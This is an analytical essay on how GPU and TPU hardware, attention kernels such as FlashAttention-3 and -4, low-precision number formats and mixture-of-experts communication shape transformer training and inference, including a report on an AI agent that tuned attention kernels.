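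FlashAttention-3 (2024) did so by giving groups of threads different jobs. *Sim-FA* (2026), a paper on simulating such programs, explains that some groups only load data while others compute. While one group works on softmax, the matrix units can process another group's tile. A second level of overlap within each group hides more of the softmax time but needs extra registers, which leaves less room for large tiles. The programmers settled this trade-off by measuring different combinations.

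Modular, a software company, lists FlashAttention-3 at 740 trillion FLOP/s on the H100, or 75% of peak, and says it is up to twice as fast as FlashAttention-2. FlashAttention-3 can also use the H100's 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports that scaling blocks of numbers separately made FlashAttention-3's numerical error 2.6 times smaller than that of a basic 8-bit version. The A100 cannot benefit from this because its matrix units do not support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

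### Exponentials become the limit

Blackwell, the B200's generation, doubled the speed of the matrix units but not of shared memory or the units that compute exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for one multiprocessor. The B200's matrix units do 8,192 FLOP per clock cycle at 16 bits, compared with 4,096 on the H100. The exponential units still produce 16 results per cycle, and shared memory still delivers 128 bytes.

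Consider a tile of 128 queries by 128 keys, with heads of width 128. Each of the two matrix products takes 2 × 128³ FLOP, and softmax needs one exponential for each of the 128² scores. On a B200 this takes

$$\frac{4 \times 128^3}{8{,}192} = 1{,}024 \text{ cycles for the products}, \qquad \frac{128^2}{16} = 1{,}024 \text{ cycles for the exponentials}.$$

On an H100, the products take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials take 1,024. If they ran one after the other, a tile would take 3,072 cycles on the H100 and 2,048 on the B200, so doubling the matrix speed would make attention only 1.5 times as fast per cycle. A program that overlaps them perfectly gets the full factor of two. Even faster matrix units would not speed it up further, because the exponentials would still take 1,024 cycles.

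The balance also depends on head width, because wider heads need more multiplication but no more exponentials. At a width of 64, which the original transformer used, a B200 would spend 512 cycles on the products and 1,024 on the exponentials.

FlashAttention-4 therefore alternates between two tiles of queries, so that the matrix units work on one while the ordinary cores and exponential units compute softmax for the other. Each tile has its own group of threads for softmax, and the program keeps the two groups from using the exponential units at the same time. A separate group rescales the running output. Blackwell makes this easier by adding 256 KB of memory to each multiprocessor, where the matrix units write their results directly. On Hopper, the H100's generation, those results took up registers that threads need for other work.

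Zadouri and colleagues also compute some of the exponentials without the special units. A program can write any exponential as a power of two, and then split the power into a whole number and a fraction:

$$2^x = 2^{\lfloor x \rfloor} \times 2^{x - \lfloor x \rfloor}.$$

The first factor is easy, because floating-point numbers already store a power of two in their exponent bits, so the program only has to add the whole number to those bits. For the second factor it uses a polynomial in the fraction f:

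$$2^f \approx 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f^2 + 0.0771f^3.$$

For $2^{-1.5}$, the whole number is −2 and the fraction is 0.5. The polynomial gives 1.41409 for $2^{0.5}$, compared with a true value of 1.41421, and dividing by four gives 0.3535.

The polynomial's largest relative error is about 0.00009, about 600 times that of the special unit. This hardly matters, because the program then rounds the weights to bfloat16 for the next matrix product, and that rounding alone can introduce an error of 0.004. After rounding, the two methods agree to within one unit in the last place on 99% of inputs.

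In Zadouri and colleagues' design, this polynomial runs on the units that do ordinary multiply-adds, which would otherwise have spare capacity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* wrongly places it on the tensor cores. *MpFA* (2026), a later attention kernel for Blackwell, divides its exponentials the same way. The polynomial needs extra registers, so FlashAttention-4 uses it for only 10 to 25% of the entries. Moving a quarter of the entries would reduce the load on the special units from 1,024 cycles per tile to 768.

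FlashAttention-4 also skips most of the rescaling. In the earlier example, the maximum rose from 3 to 5, so the program multiplied everything it had accumulated by e⁻². But softmax gives the same answer whatever number the program subtracts, as long as nothing overflows. FlashAttention-4 therefore keeps the old maximum unless the new one would require rescaling by a factor of more than 256. In the example, it keeps 3, and the sum becomes 1.135 + e² + e⁻¹ = 8.892. The score of 5 then gets a weight of e²/8.892 = 0.83, the same as 1/1.203.

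In the backward pass, shared memory is the main limit. For a tile of the same size, the five matrix products take 2,560 cycles and the shared-memory traffic takes 3,328, or 30% more. FlashAttention-4 uses a Blackwell feature that lets two blocks of threads carry out one matrix product together, with each loading half of one input. This cuts the traffic to 2,688 cycles. (The paper's introduction puts the excess of non-matrix work over matrix work at 25 to 60%, which does not match these figures or the even balance in the forward pass.)

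The finished program reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak. In the forward pass, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN 9.13 library and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a version written in Triton, a simpler language for GPU kernels.

### Nvidia adds faster exponential units

Nvidia doubled the exponential rate to 32 per cycle in Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation. The tile's exponentials, which take 1,024 cycles on a B200, take 512 on a B300, half as long as its matrix products. Nvidia had described the chip publicly by August 2025, before the *FlashAttention-4* paper of March 2026, so the change cannot have been a response to that paper. More likely, Nvidia's own library engineers had run into the same limit.

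*Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (Hu, 2026) cites Nvidia's figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Matrix throughput per cycle doubles, while exponential throughput doubles in 32-bit arithmetic and quadruples in 16-bit. If the matrix figure applies to 16-bit products, the tile would take 512 cycles of matrix work on Rubin. Its exponentials would take 512 cycles in 32 bits, the same even balance as on the B200, or 256 cycles in 16 bits. Programmers would therefore have to compute softmax's exponentials in 16 bits to benefit fully.

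Faster exponential units also reduce the value of software that works around slow ones. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) went further than FlashAttention-4. When no mask applies and heads have a width of 128, their program subtracts one fixed number from every score, so it never rescales, and approximates all the exponentials with ordinary arithmetic. On a B200, its unmasked forward pass was 13% faster than FlashAttention-4's. They expect the approximation to help less on a B300, because the exponential units would no longer be a bottleneck.

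The gain is also smaller for language models, which mask later tokens. Masking requires the program to use a more cautious method, and its forward pass was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's, although its backward pass was 8% faster. In one test without masking, the matrix units were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would increase speed by less than 4%.

Other parts of a transformer use the special units too. Hu replaced functions such as SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with polynomials in four models on Nvidia's GB200 system. Complete training steps became 2.7%, 2.9% and 8.0% faster in three models and 0.3% faster in the fourth. It is less clear whether the models learned equally well. After about 100 billion tokens, their training loss differed from that of unmodified runs by between −0.107 and +0.079. On Kaplan's scaling curve, 2.7% more compute lowers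 the loss by about 0.1%, or a few thousandths at typical values. One pair of runs per model is too few to tell whether the speedup outweighs any loss of quality.

### The delay between chip and software

| Chip | Announced | Attention program | Code released | Highest share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | 73% |
| H100 | 2022 | FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | 75% |
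| B200 | 2024 | FlashAttention-4 | 2025 | 71% |

The delay fell from about three years to one, although three cases do not establish a trend. The A100's delay was long partly because nobody had published FlashAttention before 2022. Customers received B200s some time after Nvidia announced them, so they had the chips for less than a year before the new program was available.

In the meantime, owners of a new chip need another program. FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, because Blackwell does not support Hopper's matrix instructions. Nvidia's cuDNN did, and in the comparison above it reached at least three quarters of FlashAttention-4's speed. The delay therefore mattered much less to people who could use Nvidia's library than to those who needed a variant it did not include and had to write their own in Triton.

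Improvements also spread quickly between teams. In a blog post on *FlashAttention-4*, its developers say they released the code eight months before the post and then worked with Nvidia to add several of its techniques to cuDNN, which now performs similarly. They wrote the program in a Python-based language, which cut the time to compile one forward kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5 and made ideas quicker to try. Other developers have already built variants of attention on the code.

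A slow attention kernel matters more as sequences get longer. Attention's two matrix products require about N/(6h) times as much arithmetic as a layer's weight matrices, where N is the sequence length in tokens and h is the width of the model. For a model as wide as GPT-3, that is 3% at 2,048 tokens and 178% at 131,072 tokens, or about half as much if the program skips masked scores. A developer training on short texts would barely notice a delay in attention software, but a developer training on very long documents could lose much of the new chip's benefit.

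### Kernels written by AI

Both FlashAttention-4 and Nvidia's competing kernel took months of manual work, according to *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Their team at Nvidia had a coding agent attempt the same job using Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The agent had programming manuals, the source code of FlashAttention-4 and a test that measured speed and gave any kernel with wrong results a score of zero. It worked for seven days without human intervention, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions.

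The best version reached 1,668 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, or 74% of peak. With masking, it was 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4 to 3.5% faster than a recent version of cuDNN. Without masking, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on sequences of 16,384 tokens or more, and differences on shorter sequences were within measurement error.

The agent's largest single gain came from changing how the kernel skipped rescaling. The previous version checked whether rescaling was necessary and branched around it if not, which forced threads to wait for one another. The new version always computes a scaling factor and sets it to 1 when no rescaling is needed. This does slightly more arithmetic but made unmasked attention 8.1% faster than the previous version. The threads that rescale the output were also running out of registers, so the agent moved eight registers per thread from the softmax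 groups to each of the other groups, which added 2.1%.

Nvidia made these measurements itself and tested the finished kernels on the same sequence lengths and settings that the agent had optimised for. It used FlashAttention-4's public timing script, which makes the comparison fairer but does not replace an independent test. The agent also adapted its kernel in 30 minutes to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and the adapted kernel was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. This is a better sign that the improvements are general.

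AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, gives the language model a smaller role. A fixed procedure picks promising programs from a collection, the model proposes a new version, and the system tests it. In Nvidia's agent, the model decides what to read, change and test. In another of Nvidia's own tests, Chen and colleagues compared their agent with three systems of the older kind, including an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on three kernels for the H100. Given the same amount of time, the agent did about 31% better than the best of the three.

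The evidence does not yet show that AI has removed the delay between chips and software. The agent had FlashAttention-4's source code to study, and its kernel was at most about 10% faster. Writing the first good kernel for a chip that nobody has programmed may well be harder. Still, AI help with writing kernels is becoming common. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a single-author paper that adapts the program to 4-bit numbers, discloses that generative AI assisted with the code and experiments.

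The agent made much larger gains on kernels that people had tuned less. On a B300, it made Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention whose computation grows only linearly with sequence length, run up to 4.1 times as fast as an established library's version, cutting one case from 1.785 milliseconds to 0.435. Years of manual tuning have given standard attention an advantage unrelated to how well it learns. If agents can tune an alternative's kernels in a week, researchers will be able to compare the two designs more fairly, though only on chips whose circuits already suit both.

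## 2022–2026: chips committed to transformer arithmetic

Programmers can rewrite a kernel in months, but a chip's circuits are fixed once it is made, so chipmakers have to choose years in advance which kinds of arithmetic to make fast. In his 2023 talk, Dally showed how Nvidia's choices had increased how fast one chip can run a trained network. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 of 2022 could do 4,000 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which could do 20,000 trillion. Both times he split the gain into factors that multiply together.

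| Source of the gain | 2012–2022 | 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic, such as matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The factor of 16 is expected because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so about 16 multipliers for 8-bit numbers fit in the space of one for 32-bit numbers. The B200's factor of two for size comes from joining two large pieces of silicon in one package. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the twelve years, which implies the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X.

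### Which programs get the speedup

These are Nvidia's own peak figures, each for the fastest number format the chip supports, which was 32-bit in 2012, 8-bit in 2022 and 4-bit in 2024. The H100 and B200 figures also count operations on zeros that the chip can skip.

Programs that need ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for work other than matrix products gained far less. The table compares the two, using Nvidia's figures for 32-bit speed.

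| Chip | Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (trillion/s) | Gain since 2012 | Fastest matrix arithmetic (trillion/s) | Gain since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | | 3.94 | |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 17 | 4,000 | 1,015 |
| B200 (2024) | 80 | 20 | 20,000 | 5,076 |
| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 33 | 50,000 | 12,690 |

The K20X had no matrix units, so both columns give its ordinary speed. The H100 could run a network made of 8-bit matrix products up to 60 times as fast as a program restricted to 32-bit arithmetic on the ordinary cores. On the B200, with 4-bit numbers, the ratio was 250.

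The third column also suggests that Dally's split understates how much manufacturing contributed. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic became 17 times faster in ten years without shorter numbers, matrix instructions or skipped zeros. Most of that speedup must have come from fitting more cores on the chip and running them faster, but Dally credits manufacturing improvements with only a factor of 2.5.

Training has gained less from faster chips than inference has. Until recently, training usually used 16-bit arithmetic, and the B200's peak for dense 16-bit matrix products is 571 times the K20X's speed. Over the same twelve years, according to Dally, the compute used to train prominent models grew about ten-million-fold. The remaining factor of about 17,500 must come mainly from using more chips for longer, so faster chips account for the smaller part of the growth.

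Peak speed also does not reflect improvements in software. Dally reports results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times complete training runs. The H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 entries had two and a half years earlier, although its peak speed in his chart is only 3.2 times the A100's. By then, better software had made the A100 itself up to 2.5 times faster.

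### Training with 8-bit numbers

The H100 was the first Nvidia chip whose matrix units could multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers, at twice the speed of 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number has one bit for its sign and seven to divide between its size and its digits. The E4M3 format uses four bits for the size and three for the digits, so it has only eight numbers from 1 up to 2, spaced 0.125 apart, and its largest number is 448. E5M2 moves one bit from the digits to the size, which raises the largest number to 57,344 but leaves only four numbers in the same interval.

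The H100's Transformer Engine mostly serves to fit a network's numbers into these formats. It multiplies each matrix by a scale factor that brings the largest entries close to the top of the range, converts the entries to 8 bits, and divides the product of the matrices by their scale factors. The master weights and the more sensitive steps stay in longer formats, as they do in 16-bit training.

Using one scale factor for a whole matrix works badly if a few entries are much larger than the rest. The factor has to be set to fit the largest entries, so the small ones lose most of their digits or become zero. One remedy is to divide the matrix into blocks and give each its own factor, so that an unusually large entry affects only the entries in its own block.

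DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used this method to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market). Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, say that no earlier open large model had used 8-bit training. Each run of 128 activations, the numbers passing between layers, had its own scale factor, and so did each 128-by-128 block of weights. One entry of a matrix product then becomes

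$$y = \sum_{k} s_k\, t_k \sum_{i \in \text{block } k} a_i w_i,$$

where $a_i$ and $w_i$ are 8-bit numbers and $s_k$ and $t_k$ are the scale factors for block k.

The H800's matrix units can compute the inner sums but cannot apply the scale factors. DeepSeek's program therefore had to move every inner sum to the ordinary cores, multiply it by the factors and add it to a running total. For each inner sum, the matrix units do 256 FLOP and the ordinary cores only about two, but at the chip's 8-bit peak those two would occupy 23% of the ordinary cores' capacity. Zhao and colleagues report that constantly moving the data also reduced efficiency.

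They also found that the matrix units lose digits when adding. The unit lines up 32 products by shifting each to match the largest, keeps 13 binary digits after the leading one and cuts off the rest. Once a running sum has reached 4,096, adding 0.4 no longer changes it. Because the unit cuts digits off instead of rounding, these errors tend to accumulate in one direction. Moving the partial sums to the ordinary cores, where the program could add them in a longer format, reduced this problem too.

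With both precautions, the relative loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25% on two earlier DeepSeek models, with 16 billion and 230 billion weights. The company didn't train DeepSeek-V3 again in 16 bits, which would have been very expensive, so the result for the largest model is an extrapolation.

Zhao and colleagues asked chipmakers for matrix units that add in 32 bits, or at a precision the programmer can choose, and that apply scale factors themselves. They cite Nvidia's Blackwell generation as an example of hardware that applies scale factors. Nvidia had announced Blackwell in March 2024, nine months before DeepSeek released the model, so the design cannot have been a response to this request. Nvidia researchers had already worked on using a separate scale factor for every 16 to 64 numbers in 2021. Applying these factors took 0.8% more energy on a test chip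 that Dally described in 2023.

### A number format that the chip did not support

DeepSeek also tried a format that stores the logarithm of each number. Spacing the logarithms evenly keeps relative precision constant, whereas in the usual floating-point formats it varies between one power of two and the next. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, Zhao and colleagues used the format for numbers that chips would send to one another. An 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than either of the H100's 8-bit formats, and a 10-bit version was about as good as 16 bits.

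They did not use it in the end. The matrix units cannot multiply logarithms, so the chip would have had to convert every number before and after sending it. The conversions need logarithms and exponentials, which the GPU computes slowly, and they would have added 50 to 100% overhead to the exchange.

This is a small but unusually clear case of hardware determining which method is used. The same people tested both formats on the same models, found that one trained better, and rejected it because the chip did not support it. Dally has also argued for logarithmic numbers. In his comparison of 4-bit formats, the largest error was 9% for logarithms, 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. Multiplying numbers stored as logarithms requires only an addition, but adding them is hard, and a matrix product needs as many additions as multiplications. Nvidia's production chips still use floating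 point.

### Four bits and a shared scale

Blackwell's matrix units work with numbers as short as 4 bits. One bit gives the sign, two give the exponent and one gives the fraction, so the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest is 12 times the smallest, so any number less than a twenty-fourth of the largest rounds to zero. If a whole matrix shared a single scale factor, most of its small entries would be rounded to zero.

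Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, therefore uses small blocks. According to Nvidia, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole matrix has one additional 32-bit factor. Suppose one block's largest entry is 6 and another block contains 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a common scale, all three small numbers round to zero. If the second block has its own factor of 1/30, the chip can store them as 6, 3 and 1.5, all of which the 4-bit format can represent. The actual result is slightly less exact because the factor is itself an 8-bit number. Each number takes 4.5 bits on average, including its share of the block's factor, while 8-bit formats take 1.8 times as much space.

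Software alone could not do this at a useful speed. DeepSeek's method needs one multiplication and one addition on the ordinary cores for every 128 products. Blocks of 16 would require these operations eight times as often. At the B200's 4-bit peak, the ordinary cores would have to do about 560 trillion FLOP/s, seven times their maximum. Blackwell's matrix units apply the factors internally, so the format is practical only on chips built for it.

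According to Nvidia, trained networks that run in NVFP4 often score within about 1% of their accuracy in 8 bits. Training in NVFP4 is harder, because the gradients include many small numbers whose errors can build up over many thousands of steps. Nvidia's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in this format. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in 8 bits. The researchers had to keep some layers in 16 bits and round gradients up or down at random so that the errors would average out. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of runs, by the company that sells the chip, on a model far smaller than the largest ones.

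Nvidia has designed Rubin on the assumption that 4-bit training works. The table gives each chip's peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. Most figures for the three newer chips come from Nvidia's specifications for eight-GPU systems.

| Number format | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point | not supported | 9,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |
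| 8-bit floating point | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 16-bit floating point | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit integer | 1,979 | 4,500 | 188 | 250 |
| 64-bit, ordinary cores | 34 | 37 | 1.25 | 33 |

(Rubin's headline figure of 50,000 applies only to running trained networks and assumes that the chip can skip some zeros.)

Even a small amount of 16-bit work would remove much of the speed advantage of 4-bit training. Rubin multiplies 4-bit matrices almost nine times as fast as 16-bit ones. If a tenth of a network's matrix arithmetic has to stay in 16 bits, that tenth takes about as long as the other nine tenths, and the average speed falls to 56% of the 4-bit peak. How much Rubin improves on its predecessor therefore depends partly on how many layers algorithms can train in 4-bit arithmetic.

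### What Blackwell Ultra gave up

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, has 208 billion transistors, as many as the B200, and uses the same manufacturing process. Nvidia still made 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast and doubled the speed of the exponential units that attention needs. But 64-bit arithmetic became 30 times slower and 8-bit integer arithmetic 24 times slower, probably because Nvidia removed circuits for them to make room. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives similar figures, with 64-bit speed falling from 40 to 1.39 trillion FLOP/s.

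The loss of integer speed shows that a format's low precision does not guarantee that new chips will run it fast. Google's first TPU used 8-bit integers, and so did the two Nvidia chips between the V100 and the H100 in Dally's chart. The B300 performs 188 trillion integer operations per second, fewer than the 261 trillion he lists for the Quadro RTX 8000, which Nvidia released in 2018. Someone who had converted a network to 8-bit integers would have to convert it to floating point to benefit from a B300.

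Scientific simulations lost more, because many need 64-bit numbers to limit rounding errors that grow over millions of steps. In its description of Rubin, Nvidia explains that a balanced chip needs enough 64-bit arithmetic to keep up with its memory, and that any more is wasted. By that standard the B300 has too little 64-bit arithmetic, since it can do only 1.25 operations for each 64-bit number it reads from memory. Rubin, in which Nvidia restored most of the lost speed, can do 12.

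Nvidia now recommends emulating 64-bit matrix products on the low-precision matrix units. The program splits each 64-bit number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces in those units and adds up the results, as one can work out 1,234 × 5,678 from products of the two-digit numbers 12, 34, 56 and 78. Nvidia lists Rubin at 200 trillion FLOP/s with this method, six times its ordinary 64-bit speed. It also reports that emulation made Quantum Espresso, a program for simulating materials, 1.5 times faster overall on one of Nvidia's workstation-class cards.

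Emulation only helps programs that consist largely of matrix products, and the pieces take up extra memory. For these reasons, AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, is less enthusiastic about it, according to *ozaki scheme*, a page in Lockwood's reference. AMD is instead making two chips, according to heise's *Back to basics*. The MI430X has circuits designed for 64-bit values, and the MI455X concentrates on formats of 4 to 16 bits. Still, three supercomputing centres, including Los Alamos National Laboratory, will base their next machines on Rubin, according to Nvidia (2026).

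### Google's TPUs kept the same design

Google's chips provide a way to check how far all this depends on the transformer. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, review five generations of training chips, from 2017 to 2025. The networks changed almost completely during that time. Transformers made up 21% of Google's TPU workload 15 months after publication, counting from the conference in December 2017, or 21 months after the paper first appeared. By 2026 their share was 74%. Recurrent networks, which include the LSTMs that accounted for 29% in 2016, fell below 0.5%. (The 2016 figures are for a chip that only ran trained networks and the 2026 figures are for training chips, so part of the difference may reflect the type of work.)

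TPU v2's block diagram still describes every training TPU that Google has built since. Each chip has two large cores, which Google confusingly calls TensorCores. Each core contains systolic arrays for matrix products, a vector unit for steps such as softmax and normalisation, and a scalar unit that controls both. Google designed TPU v2 before the transformer paper appeared, and adapted the design to transformers mainly by enlarging these parts. Two arrays of 128 by 128 multipliers became four of 256 by 256, and the vector unit can now do any of its operations in four places per lane, up from two more limited ones.

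Google found a new use for the SparseCore, which transformers seemed to make unnecessary. It takes up about 5% of the chip and looks up entries in the huge tables that recommendation systems use. As those systems became a smaller share of the work, Google also used it to run all-reduces and other data exchanges between chips while the main cores multiplied matrices.

Jouppi and colleagues list six early decisions that other companies' AI chips now share: systolic arrays, short floating-point formats with a wide range, HBM, custom links between chips, on-chip memory that software controls directly, and vector units. A network without attention could also use all six if it consisted mostly of large matrix products and tolerated short number formats.

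Most of what Nvidia has added since 2022 is also useful beyond transformers. Despite its name, the Transformer Engine could also serve a convolutional network, because it scales numbers for low-precision matrix products. The faster exponential units are the clearest exception, because they mainly help softmax. On this evidence, the chips depend much more on dense low-precision multiplication than on the transformer itself.

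Two things weaken that conclusion. First, a block diagram doesn't show proportions, which changed a great deal. TPU v2 needed 66 FLOP per byte of memory traffic to reach its 16-bit peak, and Ironwood needs 316. An LSTM step with an intensity of 30 FLOP per byte, as in the earlier V100 example, could reach 46% of peak on TPU v2 but only 9% on Ironwood. Second, larger arrays are harder to fill. An attention head of width 128 occupies half of a 256-by-256 array, but would have filled one of TPU v2's smaller arrays. The later chips can still run other networks, but those networks get a smaller share of the improvement.

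The design's long life is also not an independent test of its generality, because Google's researchers developed their networks on these chips. A network that ran slowly on them had less chance of becoming a large part of the workload. Stable hardware and the transformer's dominance could each have helped produce the other. Jouppi and colleagues, who helped design the TPUs, point out that stability let Google reuse its software from one generation to the next, which would further favour existing types of network.

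### Chips for one architecture or one model

Some companies have gone further and given up generality. In June 2024 Etched, an American start-up, announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. It claimed that a server with eight of them would process over 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and could replace 160 H100s. Etched published these figures before customers had the chip.

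A forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, so the claim implies at least 8,750 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip. That rate was far beyond any GPU on sale in 2024, but it is half of Rubin's 8-bit peak, and Rubin can also run other kinds of network. A specialised chip that arrives one generation late could therefore lose much of its advantage even if the transformer remains dominant.

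It is also unclear how much a chip can gain by running only transformers. Eliminating the 16 to 22% overhead that Dally gives for matrix instructions would save at most 18% of their energy. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from using the freed space for more multipliers, which need more data from memory.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, removes the memory traffic instead by building the weights of one particular model into the circuits. In February 2026 it announced a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and claimed about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. A B200 has to read all the weights from HBM for each token it generates for one user. At 4 bits each, the weights take 4 GB, so the B200's 8 TB/s of bandwidth limits it to about 2,000 tokens per second. Taalas's chip does not have this limit, so the claimed speed is plausible. A GPU compares better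 when it serves many users, because it can read the weights once for all of them. Taalas also acknowledged that its very short number formats, some only 3 bits long, reduce the model's quality somewhat.

The drawback is that nobody can update the chip's weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when the chip appeared. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months by changing only a small part of the design, which would reduce the problem considerably if it works for larger models.

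The delay is longer for a chip restricted to one architecture. Jouppi and colleagues put the time to design, make and deploy an accelerator at two to three years, and Google assumes a service life of six years when it calculates emissions. A company that starts such a chip today is betting that the architecture will stay in use for eight or nine years, about as long as the transformer has existed. A company starting a specialized chip in 2016 might reasonably have designed it for multilayer perceptrons and LSTMs, which then dominated Google's TPU workload. The chip would have arrived in 2018 or 2019, as transformers were replacing them.

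Suppose that a GPU remains useful for six years, but after two years customers abandon the model architecture that a specialised chip was built for. The specialised chip must then do three times as much work per dollar in those two years to match the GPU's lifetime total. The figure would be lower if early work is worth more, as it usually is when faster chips keep arriving. Even a partial change in architecture could leave the specialised chip unable to run new models. Dally's 2024 talk included Hymba, an Nvidia design that combines attention with a modern kind of recurrent layer. A GPU needs only new kernels to run such a hybrid, but a chip with circuits for attention alone could not run it.

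Nvidia has specialised by task instead. Its Rubin platform pairs ordinary Rubin GPUs with the Groq 3 LPX, a separate accelerator for running trained models. The accelerator supplies fast on-chip memory and the GPUs supply HBM, so customers can speed up text generation without committing all their hardware to it.

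## 2024–2026: expert models and text generation move the limit to links and memory

Faster matrix units help only if a model requires enough arithmetic for each byte they receive. Two developments since 2024 have reduced this ratio. First, many large models are now mixtures of experts (MoE), which do much less arithmetic per token but send tokens between chips in almost every layer. TechInformed credits DeepSeek with helping to make MoE mainstream in 2025, and says that OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI now also use it. Second, people increasingly use models that produce long intermediate reasoning and long answers, which have to be generated step by step.

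### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same fully connected part. An MoE layer has many smaller versions of that part, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 experts, plus one that processes every token. The layer scores each of the 256 using the token's list of numbers and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. It then adds up the experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

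If the model sends too many tokens to the same expert, the chip that holds it falls behind and the others have to wait. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a remedy. The program adds a correction to each expert's score before choosing eight experts for each token. After every training step, it slightly lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The correction affects which experts a token uses, but not how much weight their outputs get.

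DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama model with 405 billion weights. They say MoE models perform as well as or better than such dense models. DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama model had different training data and methods, so the tenfold difference doesn't measure how much compute MoE alone saves.

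In return, the chips have to exchange much more data. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs, so each layer needs two all-to-all exchanges, one to send tokens to their experts and one to return the results. Dividing 671 billion weights among 61 layers of 257 experts gives about 43 million weights per expert, so an expert does about 86 million FLOP for each token in the forward pass. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, or 21 KB in total. That works out to about 4,100 FLOP for each byte sent. Keeping a GPU of the H100's speed busy with 8-bit arithmetic over a 400-gigabit port would require about 39,600 FLOP per byte.

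Longer lists of numbers would not improve this ratio, because the experts' matrices and the traffic would grow by the same factor. MoE also makes each matrix product smaller, because each expert receives only one in 32 tokens if they spread evenly. An H100 needs nearly 300 tokens per copy of the weights to become compute-bound, so an MoE layer needs a batch of more than 9,000 tokens.

### Training on chips with slower links

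Export rules created something close to a natural experiment. DeepSeek used H800s, which do 8-bit and 16-bit matrix arithmetic as fast as the H100 but have slower links. Nvidia cut their NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions, to comply with the rules.

This reduction hurts tensor parallelism most. DeepSeek-V3 uses about as many weights per token in each layer as a dense transformer of the same width, so the earlier formula for dense layers gives a reasonable estimate. If each layer were split across eight GPUs, a full training step would do about 4,500 FLOP for each byte sent. In the time NVLink takes to send one byte, an H100 can do 2,200 FLOP at its 16-bit peak and an H800 can do 4,900. These transfers would therefore add about half to the computing time on an H100, but on an H800 they would take longer than the arithmetic. For this reason, DeepSeek trained without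 tensor parallelism and divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline instead.

The experts' traffic still had to cross InfiniBand, because the 64 GPUs sat in eight servers. Each GPU could send 50 GB/s over InfiniBand and, in practice, about 160 GB/s over NVLink. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, the token would cross the network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to four servers, choosing those whose best experts had the highest combined scores for that token. The token crossed the network once per server, and NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs. Because NVLink was 3.2 times as fast, it could deliver a token to about 3.2 experts per server without causing a delay. By this calculation, the model could have used 13 experts per token across four servers, instead of eight, in the same communication time.

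Even with this limit, communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek's engineers hid most of the communication with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds data into the pipeline from both ends. Each GPU runs one batch forward and another backward, computing on one while data for the other are in transit. The schedule requires two copies of the weights in each pipeline and uses up to 20 of each GPU's multiprocessors, about 15%, to move data instead of computing.

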